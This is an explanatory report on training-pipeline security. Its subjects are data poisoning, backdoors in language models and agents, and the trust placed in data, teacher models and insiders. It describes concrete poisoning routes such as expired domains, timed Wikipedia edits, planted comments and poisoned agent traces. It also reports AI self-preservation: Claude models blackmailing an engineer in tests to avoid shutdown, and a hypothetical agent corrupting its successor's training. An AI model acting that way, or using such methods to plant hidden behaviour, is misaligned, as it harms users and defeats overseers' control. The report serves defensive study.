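# Securing the training of machine-learning models: untrusted data, untrusted models and private training data

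## What is a training pipeline, and which parts of it must be trusted?

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which programs get their behaviour from examples instead of from rules written by people. Its most prominent products today are large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Training sets the billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, on which the model's behaviour depends.

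The training pipeline is every step from collecting data to releasing a model, including filtering, pretraining, post-training and evaluation. Pretraining is the first and largest training stage, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Post-training then uses examples, preferences and graded tasks to turn the pretrained model into an assistant or an agent. Many people and programs contribute to these steps, and the developer does not control most of them. Security engineers call a part of a system "trusted" when the safety of the whole depends on it, whether or not it deserves that trust.

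### How data becomes behaviour

A toy model shows why the data matters. It completes the sentence "The capital of Australia is" with either "Canberra" or "Sydney". It has one parameter, w, and gives "Canberra" the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). Training takes one page at a time and adjusts w to make the word on that page more probable. Under the standard rule, with a step size of 1, a page with "Canberra" raises w by 1 − p and a page with "Sydney" lowers it by p. If w starts at 0, the first "Canberra" page raises it to 0.5, which raises p from 50% to 62%. After many more pages, w might reach 4, where p is 98%.

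Suppose the model has a second parameter, v, which matters only when an odd string of characters appears earlier on the page. The probability then depends on w + v. Ordinary pages never contain the string, so training on them never changes v. If someone plants ten pages that contain the string followed by "Sydney", while the ordinary pages keep w at 4, training on the planted pages lowers v until the probability of "Canberra" after the string falls from 98% to 16%. Without the string it is still 98%, so anyone testing the model with ordinary questions would notice nothing.

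Planting those pages is data poisoning, which means adding or altering training data to change how the trained model behaves. The result is a backdoor, a behaviour learned in training that appears only when a particular word, string or situation, called the trigger, is present. In text, a trigger can be a token, a whole sentence or even a style of writing (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*).

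In a real model, no single parameter carries the label v. Each example changes many parameters slightly, and each parameter plays a part in many contexts. Training data works somewhat like program code that nobody reads line by line. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) write in *AI Integrity*, a report on protecting advanced models from tampering, that security tools can flag a modified line of code, whereas a poisoned example becomes part of the model's learned behaviour and leaves no obvious trace. But a line of code has a fixed effect, while the effect of an example depends on all the others, so even the attacker cannot be sure what a planted page will do.

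### From a web page to a released model

Most developers keep their pipelines secret, but the Allen Institute for AI, a US research institute, published the data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 family of language models along with the finished models (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Readers can therefore follow a single document through the pipeline.

The owner of a personal website can change a programming tutorial on it at any time, and so can anyone else with access to the site. At some point a crawler, a program that visits and copies web pages, copies the tutorial. The largest public collection of such copies comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation. One month's collection, described in *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), holds 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains. Whoever controls one of those domains can choose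 what text the crawler finds there. The crawl's operator decides which pages the crawler visits and stores the copies that developers later download.

Ettinger and colleagues began with 104 of these collections, which held 252.6 billion documents. Software stripped the formatting from each page, and simple rules then discarded pages on blocklisted sites, pages of unsuitable length, spam and anything not in English. This left 38.8 billion documents, and removing duplicates cut the number to 9.7 billion. Where several pages were nearly identical, the team kept the one crawled most recently. This sensibly favors fresh pages, but it also means that a lightly altered copy of our tutorial, crawled later, could displace the original.

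Next a small model, the quality classifier, scored every page. The team had trained it to favour text resembling certain collections of questions, answers and chatbot conversations. The scores determined how often each page appeared in training. In one example from Ettinger and colleagues, the bottom 40% of pages are removed and the top 5% appear seven times each. About 3.15 billion web documents went into pretraining, roughly one in eighty of those at the start. They made up 76% of a mix of about 6 trillion tokens, and most of the rest was academic papers and code.

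If the tutorial survives, the model trains on it during pretraining, and perhaps again later in another form. Pretraining was followed by a shorter stage, "midtraining", on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve mathematics, coding and reasoning. More than half of those tokens came from sources that the team labels synthetic, a term for training data written by a model. One such source consists of Reddit posts reworked into flashcards, so a person's text can enter training after a model has rewritten it.

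Post-training relied on other models even more. For the version of Olmo 3 that reasons step by step before answering, the team assembled about 2.3 million prompts with worked answers. Many of the answers came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, two open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Training a student model to imitate a teacher model's outputs is called distillation. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote the tests used to filter the programming answers. A second round trained Olmo 3 to prefer better answers, using 200,000 prompts that each had a better answer from a large Qwen 3 model and a worse one from a small Qwen 3 model. In the last round, Olmo 3 produced its own answers and received rewards for good ones. Fixed programs graded the mathematics and code, and another language model graded some of the open-ended conversation.

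To remove unwanted traces of the teachers, the team filtered out answers that mentioned other developers, contained too many Chinese characters, or had "Chinese political values reflected in reasoning chains". Such a filter can miss traces that nobody thought to look for.

The team ran all of this on software partly taken from others, including tools for extracting text, identifying languages, generating answers and merging versions of the model. A malicious change to one of these tools could alter the data or the weights without anyone tampering with a web page. The finished file is also at risk, even if training went well. Banerjee and Aarne worry that an attacker could train a poisoned model elsewhere and replace the real one with it. To guard against this, they recommend checksums, which are short codes computed from a file that change if the file does.

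Commercial pipelines have the same stages and more contributors. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text alone. The sources include Common Crawl, the code-hosting site GitHub, Anthropic's own crawler, licensed collections, scanned or otherwise acquired physical texts, and private datasets from other, unnamed third parties. Anthropic also trained on chats and coding sessions from users who allowed it, may have used data from employees' work with internal versions, and drew some synthetic data from models it has not released. Other developers use outside models to help select training text. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), the technical report on a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, describes two filters built from Alibaba's Qwen models. One removes advertising and menus line by line, and the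 other scores whole documents for qualities such as accuracy and safety.

A developer must trust some of these contributors much more than others. The developer does not have to trust 33 million domain owners to be honest, because each controls only a few pages and filters screen those pages. More trust is needed in the quality classifier, which processes every page, a teacher model that writes hundreds of thousands of answers, the program that assigns rewards, and the people who can edit any of these.

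### Keeping harm out and secrets in

Securing a training pipeline has two separate goals, integrity and confidentiality. Integrity means that nobody has altered the data or the model without authorisation, and poisoning violates it. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the data. It fails when an employee copies a dataset or an intruder steals it, and it can also fail through the model itself, because models sometimes store particular training examples and can reproduce them.

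Confidentiality matters even for data from the open web. Ettinger and colleagues found that their crawl of academic PDFs had picked up documents with sensitive personal details. To filter them, they asked whether each type of document was meant for the public. A conference paper lists its authors' employers on purpose, for example, but a bank statement with the same facts does not belong in training. Human annotators helped define the categories, and Google's Gemma 3 models sorted the files. This step removed 4.9% of the collection. The check for personal details covered only the first page of each file, so it could have missed details on later pages.

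A failure of one goal can cause a failure of the other. In *SoK*, a study of attackers who work together, Duddu, He and colleagues (2026) describe how one attacker can design poisoned data that makes a model memorise more, so that a second attacker can more easily work out whether a particular record was in the training set. The reverse can also happen. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep their filtering methods secret, because someone who has studied a filter can write poisoned data that passes it.

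### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on integrity by the attacker's goal into sabotage, which makes a model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run, and subversion, which makes it serve someone else. The two require different tests. Developers measure performance constantly, so they tend to notice a general decline, but subversion through a well-made backdoor leaves ordinary performance intact.

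Banerjee and Aarne divide subversion into three grades. The mildest is a consistent political slant, which testers can find by repeatedly asking about sensitive subjects. Removing it is harder, because it is hard to trace to particular documents among trillions of tokens. Backdoors are more serious. The most serious is a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group, with or without a trigger. They point out that the same poisoning method might produce either a simple backdoor or an elaborate loyalty, depending on how capable the model is. If so, an attack that does little to a weak model could do much more to a strong one.

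*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the classification from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, instead sorts attacks by the property they violate. It lists data poisoning under both availability (whether a system works when people need it) and integrity, and for generative models it also lists backdoor poisoning under privacy. Much of what Banerjee and Aarne call sabotage would fall under availability. Some cases are hard to place in either scheme. For example, a coding model that writes insecure programs for one government's contractors is a worse product for them, but the attack is meant to let somebody else exploit the flaws, and Banerjee and Aarne count it as subversion.

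### What different attackers can do

The weakest attacker is an outsider who can only publish text, but that text can still enter a training pipeline. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which concludes a US intelligence research programme on hidden behaviour in models, cites work in which attackers steer a language model by altering public data, with no direct access to the model. Outsiders cannot tell whether their text will pass the filters or how it will affect the model if it does, and Banerjee and Aarne compare the method to "spray and pray". Chatbot users have slightly more access if the developer trains on their conversations or ratings.

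A supplier delivers a dataset, model or piece of software that the developer has chosen to use. *Malice in Agentland* (2025), a study of backdoors in AI agents, describes three ways to plant one. A vendor can sell poisoned records of agents at work. The maker of a base model can hide a backdoor in it, which later training on clean data may not remove. An attacker can also tamper with the websites and tools that an agent uses while the developer is recording its behaviour, without touching the dataset.

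Banerjee and Aarne argue that poisoning post-training data mostly requires an insider, because most of that data is private, though they allow for exceptions such as user ratings. The exceptions seem to be larger than that, since Olmo 3's post-training data came mostly from public collections and other companies' models. When a developer buys private data, as Anthropic does, the seller could also poison it without being an insider.

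Insiders can read the filters, edit datasets directly and learn where monitoring is weak. Junior engineers have this access because their work requires it. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about executives, who may be able to override security controls and influence the reviews that would expose them. The threat of prosecution deters some insiders.

States can publish text in bulk, break into networks, compromise suppliers and recruit staff. Their main restraint is the diplomatic consequences of getting caught. Banerjee and Aarne rate states the most likely to attack a model's integrity, based on their motives, resources and past sabotage of industrial systems, not on a count of poisoned models. They leave out ordinary criminals because poisoning pays badly compared with ransomware or theft. Criminals remain a threat to confidentiality, though, because they can sell stolen data.

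The last attacker is a model that helps train other models. Banerjee and Aarne describe an AI agent with goals its developers did not intend, which tampers with the training of its successor so that the successor shares those goals. They think current models probably lack the ability to do this, but expect that to change soon. Models already have the access they would need, because they write, filter and grade training data for other models. A teacher model with no goals of its own might also pass on harm if it carries somebody else's backdoor, and its developer may not know the backdoor exists. An untrusted model is one in which nobody can rule out hidden behaviour, either because of who made it or because no one can check it well enough.

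## Where does harmful training data come from?

To poison a model, an attacker must first get data into a collection that a developer will use. Researchers long assumed that attackers could do this and studied the effects of the data once it was there. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two cheap ways for an outsider to get the data in.

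### Expired domains and timed edits

An attacker can insert harmful pictures into image collections such as LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned pictures, by buying expired domain names. Storage costs and copyright discourage the makers of such collections from distributing the pictures themselves, so they publish web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures from those addresses. Website owners rent their domain names, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can take over the name and serve a different picture from the old address, under the old caption. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M for $60 a year.

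Researchers bought six expired domains that had hosted pictures for each of ten image collections, served no pictures from them, and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. To test whether so few pictures would matter, they trained an image-recognition model on a private copy of LAION-400M after replacing 1,000 of its pictures (0.00025% of the total). In attacks aimed at ten different labels, the model gave the chosen picture the attacker's label 60% of the time.

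Wikipedia is harder to tamper with for long, because volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes. However, developers train on periodic snapshots of the site. When Carlini and colleagues studied these snapshots, the English ones began on the 1st and 20th of each month, and software copied the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. The researchers could therefore use the timing of earlier snapshots to predict when an article would be copied, usually to within half an hour. An edit made just before then stays in the snapshot permanently, even if a volunteer removes it from the site ten minutes later.

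The team estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles, and a median of 8.2% in the other languages they studied, after allowing for malicious edits that would come too late or that volunteers would undo too early. Account bans and limits on rapid editing would probably keep an attacker below those figures. The team also searched two image collections for signs that somebody had already used the expired-domain attack. They found one domain with changed pictures and a new owner, who was using it to show advertisements.

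Checksums stop the expired-domain attack. The maker of the list publishes one for each picture, and the download software discards any picture that no longer matches. The software also discards many harmless pictures, because websites often resize or re-encode them. Of 2.9 million pictures still online from a 2018 collection, only 1.1 million matched the originals. Six of the collections adopted checksums after the team warned them, but three large collections released in 2023, after the team had published its warning, still lacked them. For Wikipedia, the team suggested copying articles in random order over 24 hours, which it estimated would protect 89.5% of them from an edit that volunteers remove at the usual speed, or holding each snapshot for a day so that corrections could be included.

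### Comments on other people's pages

These fixes do little for the web text that now makes up most of pretraining. Common Crawl stores copies of pages, so someone who buys a domain cannot change what is already in the archive. The new owner can still publish harmful text for the next crawl to collect, and there is no trusted earlier version to check a new page against. Wikipedia has also become a small target, making up 0.067% of the documents in the corpus used to train Olmo 3.

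Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, looked instead at comment sections, where an attacker can write on thousands of sites without owning any. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4%. In their own copies of such pages, they replaced real comments with planted ones and ran the pages through the text extraction and filters used for Olmo 3. The planted text survived extraction 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters. Multiplying the three figures gives 0.13% of pages, about twice Wikipedia's share. An attacker who tried only pages with comments would succeed about once in 25 attempts. The team posted only to its own test sites, and real sites may block automated posting, which would lower these numbers. Planting text in advertisements failed completely because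 they load through scripts that Common Crawl's crawler does not run.

The team then trained small models on text that included planted questions and answers favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When the planted text made up 0.1% of the tokens, the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, favoured the attacker's choice in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. When it made up 0.001%, the figure was 63.7%. Ordinary post-training then cut the gap between the poisoned and clean models to less than 3 percentage points in both cases, so getting text into the corpus does not guarantee a lasting effect.

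### Recorded agents, annotators and users

Agents, the models that browse websites and operate software, are trained partly on traces, which record what an agent saw at each step and what it did next. *Malice in Agentland* tested the three attacks described earlier on open-weight models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In the main experiments, the backdoor made the agent send private information to the attacker's server.

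An attacker who sells traces can plant a backdoor with a small number of poisoned ones. The researchers mixed poisoned traces into a set of about 4,000 from customer-service work, then tested the trained agent on 115 tasks, three times each. The attack success rate was zero with 40 poisoned traces, 1% with 80, and 97% with 100. For web browsing, 454 poisoned steps among about 45,000 gave a success rate of 99% on 165 tasks, each run twice. When a developer started from a model that already had the backdoor, the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time after training on thousands of clean examples.

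Developers often let a strong teacher agent explore websites and tools unsupervised, then train a smaller student on the traces. Someone who controls one of those websites can hide an instruction in the page's code, where the agent reads it but people do not see it. If the teacher follows the instruction, the trace shows it reading the hidden text and leaking data, and the student learns to do the same. When 5% of the traces were poisoned, the student leaked data in every customer-service test. When 2.3% were poisoned, it leaked data in 92% of the web tests, even though two other models had labelled and scored the web traces to filter out bad ones.

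This attack closely resembles prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in text that an agent will read. To compare the two, the researchers tried the same hidden text on the student model before training, and it worked in 17% of the customer-service tests and 41% of the web tests. After training on the poisoned traces, it worked almost every time. The experiment assumes that the teacher model visits a page the attacker controls, and the researchers arranged this themselves.

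Practice environments, where an agent learns from rewards instead of recordings, have a related weakness. The reward in the customer-service environment depended only on whether the agent finished the task, so an agent that also leaked the customer's data would get the same reward.

Developers also train on people's judgements, which they buy from annotation companies or collect from users. Commonly, they train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A dishonest annotator can choose the harmful answer whenever a trigger appears in the question and judge honestly the rest of the time. The reward model learns to score harmful answers highly when the trigger is present, and the chatbot can learn from those scores to produce them.

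The evidence here is from experiments. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) ran 2,000 poisoned preference examples from a published attack through standard text filters, which accepted them at rates within about 6 percentage points of those for the clean originals. An ordinary user supplies far fewer ratings than a paid annotator, but one person can open many accounts. An intruder at an annotation company could alter its data as well as steal it.

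### What has happened outside the laboratory

Showing that a real campaign has poisoned a model requires evidence that the campaign's text entered the training data and changed the model's behavior. None of the best-known cases has evidence of both.

The largest case involves the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Few people read them. The Decoder cites traffic data showing that one of the sites gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, which fits the common view that the network targets web crawlers. In early 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 of the network's false stories and found that they repeated the falsehoods in 33% of answers.

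Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so a false story can reach the user without having changed the model. Retrieved data is easy to confuse with training data. Despite its headline, Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) quotes a NewsGuard passage about chatbots' "retrieved data". Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a technology journalist who invented a hot-dog-eating championship on a personal website. Leading chatbots repeated the story within 24 hours, far too soon for anyone to have trained a new model on it. Search probably also explains why chatbots still cite Russian outlets under EU sanctions, as Nilsson-Julien reported in July in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026).

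The best evidence about training comes from *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the disinformation research group DFRLab. It found articles from Pravda and a second operation, Glassbridge, in Common Crawl, a source that most developers use, along with "further signs of LLM ingestion". The propaganda's effect on any trained model is still an inference, since filters may have removed the articles. A convincing test would need to compare a chatbot with search switched off to a model trained without them.

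Some activists are open about wanting to corrupt training data. Poison Fountain, a service that drew press attention in January 2026, offers website owners corrupted data to feed to AI crawlers. Owners can set their servers to forward a crawler's request to the service, which generates a new text or program each time. Futurism reported that, according to an insider, the data includes code full of logic errors and other bugs.

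Zhang and colleagues checked 322 of these documents by hand and found errors in 68%. They then tested whether public filters would remove the documents. The filters passed 93.6% of the code, almost the same share as for ordinary code from GitHub (95.0%). They passed between 0.1% and 50.8% of the text, depending on the filters used. Most of the rejected text failed a rule about how many words contain letters, which removes genuine technical documentation even more often. None of the filters checked whether the content was correct. The code result applies only if somebody uploads the programs to public repositories, where developers collect code.

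Very little of the output has been found in crawled data or pretraining datasets. In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl captured 14 Poison Fountain documents, all from the service's own address. After scanning more than 443 million documents, Zhang and colleagues also found one page from another tool, Nepenthes, in a released pretraining dataset. Nepenthes generates endless nonsense to waste a crawler's time, not to teach a model anything in particular. The team did not train models on any of these documents, so they could not show an effect. Fourteen documents with unrelated errors and no shared trigger seem unlikely to affect a model, but the pass rate for code suggests that a much larger campaign could get a lot of bad code past the filters.

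In the third case, *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, February 2025) claimed that text in a public code repository had poisoned R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Pliny the Liberator is the pen name of someone who publishes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get chatbots to ignore their safety rules. The repository held jailbreaks for more than 25 models. The pair reported that R1, without web access, dropped its restrictions when a prompt mentioned Pliny's work, and concluded that DeepSeek had trained on the repository.

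R1 may well have learned about Pliny in training, but it could have done so from social media or news articles. Its safeguards may also have been so weak that many similar prompts would have worked. Testing the prompt with an invented name, or on a model older than the repository, would have helped distinguish these explanations, but the two authors, one of whom wrote the repository, report no such comparison. They also did not examine DeepSeek's training data, so the repository's effect on the model is an inference.

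### Harm without an attacker

Training data can also do harm that nobody intended. Much of what people write about AI, from science fiction to safety research, describes systems that deceive their makers or resist shutdown. Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), suggested in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* that this writing could make models misaligned, meaning that they act on goals their developers did not intend. When a developer tells a pretrained model that it is an AI assistant, the model may use the AIs described in its training data to predict what an AI would do next.

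Readers of the post offered some early evidence. One pointed to an Anthropic experiment in which training on documents about reward hacking, or cheating to get a high score, led models to do it. Another quoted Anthropic's report on Claude 4. An early version of the model sometimes mentioned a fictional chicken company as if it were real. Anthropic's researchers had invented the company for a published study of misaligned AI. Text from safety research had evidently entered a commercial model's training data, though mentioning a fictional company is far from bad behaviour.

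The main controlled test, *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AIs behaving badly in one model's data and well in the other's. The team then tested each model on thousands of short scenarios, each with two possible actions, one of them misaligned.

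| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the synthetic documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad-AI documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Good-AI documents added | 9% | 6% |

The good-AI documents had a large effect, which carried over to scenarios they did not cover. The evidence that bad portrayals do harm is much weaker. Adding them raised the rate from 45% to 51% on scenarios that the documents described, and not at all on the others. A model that chose at random would score 50%, so these two rates may be weak evidence of any settled tendency. Removing AI discussion lowered the rate, but the filter also removed neutral and favourable discussion, so the improvement may not be due to the removal of bad portrayals. The team also trained each version only once, because each run was expensive.

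After post-training, the model with the added bad-AI documents was less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. However, some of the harm lasted when they added the bad-AI text only near the end of pretraining. The benefit of the good-AI documents also lasted through post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with those documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

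Anthropic looked for the same mechanism in its own products. In tests in 2025, Claude models working in a fictional company sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this behavior to gaps in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chats and rarely covered agents with tools. They argue that in unfamiliar situations the model falls back on expectations about AIs that it learned in pretraining, most likely from science fiction. In a related test, Claude behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a different name. Training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

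A public Anthropic post, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts*, makes the stronger claim that the behaviour originally came from internet text about evil, self-preserving AI. But the experiments added good stories about AI without removing bad ones, and adding good stories could reduce the behaviour even if bad ones didn't cause it. A small set of chats in which Claude advised users on their own ethical dilemmas worked at least as well, cutting the average rate of such behaviour across three tests from 22% to about 1%. That result fits the explanation that the behaviour came from missing safety training, and doesn't require science fiction to be a cause.

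Commenters on TurnTrout's post raised several objections. Bronson Schoen pointed to an analysis of which training passages most influenced a model's statement that it preferred to keep running. The top passage featured HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but the next was about an exhausted man facing a snake. Models may learn self-preservation from almost any story about living things, in which case filtering out fictional AIs would not remove it. Raemon expected highly capable systems to work out deception for themselves, and also wanted the AIs that help with safety research to know how things go wrong. TurnTrout replied that the concern was what a model tends to do, not what it knows.

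Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who writes about AI risk, agreed with the hypothesis but feared that people would use it to blame those who warn about AI. TurnTrout then added a notice asking developers to change how they train models rather than what people say. Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples worked much better than filtering out discussion of AI. This makes the request easier to accept, since adding examples does not require anyone to stop writing about the dangers.

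## How much poisoned data does it take, and does later training remove the effect?

Researchers used to measure poison as a share of the training data. For example, in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the corpus. They thought this realistic because the timed edits described earlier could poison nearly 0.3% of a widely used corpus through Wikipedia, which supplied 4.3% of it.

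If an attack's success depends on the share of training data that is poisoned, larger models are harder to poison, because developers train them on more text. A common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for a model with 13 billion parameters. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of that data would have to plant 260 million tokens, roughly the length of two thousand novels.

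### 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained models of each size on 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. The training sets therefore ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The team placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in each set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

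The team gave the models 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the text the models wrote. Perplexity measures how improbable the tokens in a text are. At a perplexity of 100, the average token had a probability of about 1 in 100. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was visibly damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 documents the attack failed at every size.

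The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training set of 12 billion tokens, and 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion.

The number of poisoned documents needed varied somewhat between models. Anthropic, one of the organisations behind the study, published charts with its summary. They show the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models beginning to produce gibberish after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents. The 600-million-parameter model needed about 150 to 250, and with 250 its text was less damaged than the other models' text.

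In the toy model of Australia's capital, ordinary pages never changed the parameter v, however many there were, which may explain why dilution did so little. Real models have no separate parameter like v, so clean data can weaken a backdoor. Larger models may offset this weakening because they learn more from each example.

Souly and colleagues also ran experiments that needed less compute. They took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. For the same number of poisoned examples seen, varying their share of the training data from 0.1% to 5% made little difference to how well the attack worked. The same held for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. They taught Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful questions only when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from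 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

*SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors in agents that use software tools, reached the same conclusion from 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half of the data, but it took hold regularly from about 1,000. Near that boundary, the outcome depended on the random seed. In *Malice in Agentland*, by contrast, 100 poisoned traces were enough for a customer-service agent. So 250 is not a universal figure, and the number needed probably depends on the behaviour, the model and the training method.

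Clean data can even make an attack stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on requests to name a bird. In 600 poisoned examples, the request came from a user with a particular first name, and the answer was an obsolete bird name from an 1838 book. After training on these alone, the model wrote like someone from the 19th century in 8% of its answers to unrelated questions from that user. When the team added 20,000 clean examples, in which other users got bird names still in use, the rate rose to 72% for the first user and stayed low for everyone else.

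In the poisoned examples, the user's name and the bird question always appear together, so the data do not determine which of them triggers the old-fashioned style. If the question contributes a and the name contributes b, training on these examples fixes only the sum a + b. Clarke and colleagues propose that most of this sum goes to the question. The clean examples contain the question without the style, which pushes a towards zero and leaves b to account for the effect. A developer who tests a suspicious dataset by training a model on it alone could miss what the same data would do in a mixture. The number of poisoned examples still mattered. In a second model, cutting it from 600 to 100 reduced the rate from 77% to 8%.

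### A backdoor that runs commands

A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish is mostly a nuisance, but the one that Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* could give an attacker control of a user's computer. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, and poisoned 0.1% of it, or 100 million tokens.

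All the later training stages used clean data. The models learned first from worked examples, half of them about the command line, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally from rewards for completing command-line tasks. The finished models were agents that wrote commands for a computer to run. If the backdoor worked, the trigger made the agent write a command to download and run a script from the attacker's server. The attacker could change that script at any time without changing the model.

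Hu and colleagues tested each kind of trigger on about 1,000 requests and let the agent attempt each request 32 times. They counted the attack as successful on a request if any of the 32 attempts contained the command. They argue that a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times and that the attacker needs only one success. The single-attempt success rate is a better guide to the risk for a user who makes one request.

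| Parameters | Trigger | Success in any of 32 attempts | Success in a single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Ordinary file path | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | Ordinary file path | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | Ordinary file path | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| 0.6 billion | Rare string | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | Rare string | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | Rare string | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Each figure is an average over three training runs, which sometimes differed widely. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with ordinary paths, the 32-attempt rate ranged from 24% to 84%. The two columns also show that the rare string worked on only some requests. If every request had carried the same 1.8% risk per attempt, roughly 40% would have succeeded at least once in 32 attempts, but only 10.5% did.

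The figures in the table come from poisoned documents that Hu and colleagues call declarations, which were invented manuals, forum answers and notes on software changes that mentioned in passing that the trigger calls for the attacker's command. The team also tried demonstrations, invented chat transcripts in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. Demonstrations worked far less well. At 4 billion parameters, they succeeded on 3.2% of requests with ordinary paths and almost none with the rare string, again in 32 attempts.

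Hu and colleagues suggest that a demonstration teaches the model a way of replying, which post-training replaces with many clean examples. A declaration, in their account, teaches something more like a fact. Clean examples of command-line use never contradict that fact, so the agent can still act on it, even in a chat format that never appeared in the poisoned data. The team did not test this explanation directly. The declarations also came in 50 styles and the demonstrations in only 20, so the declarations' greater variety may explain some of the difference.

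To use the rare-string trigger, an attacker has to place a run of unusual characters somewhere the agent will read it. The ordinary trigger was any file path containing a particular company's name, and the company's own staff would type such paths without the attacker's help. This trigger worked equally well on paths that were in the poisoned data and paths that were not, so the model had learned the general pattern.

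The trigger alone does not explain the gap between 92.7% and 10.5%, because the tasks also differed. The file paths appeared in requests to set something up, where downloading and running a script is a natural step. The rare string appeared in unrelated tasks, such as checking files, and the team had excluded requests to download or install anything. An agent is probably easier to push into a download when the task already calls for one. In the tests without a trigger, the poisoned agents almost never wrote the command, but those tests also used unrelated tasks, so they do not show what the agent would do with a setup request that named another company.

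### Why the two studies do not give one law

Souly and colleagues found 250 poisoned documents to be enough, but that number had no effect in the five models on which Hu and colleagues tried it. Comparing document counts is misleading, though, because the documents differed in length. Hu and colleagues' documents averaged about 200 tokens, compared with 1,680 for Souly and colleagues' gibberish documents. Hu and colleagues' run with 2,500 documents poisoned 500,000 of 100 billion tokens (0.0005%), which is close to the 420,000 poisoned tokens in Souly and colleagues' study.

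| Study and model | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 0.6 billion | 12 billion | 250 | 420,000 | 0.0035% | Gibberish after the trigger |
| Souly and colleagues, 13 billion | 260 billion | 250 | 420,000 | 0.00016% | Gibberish after the trigger |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion, ordinary path | 100 billion | 250 | about 50,000 | 0.00005% | 0% in 32 attempts |
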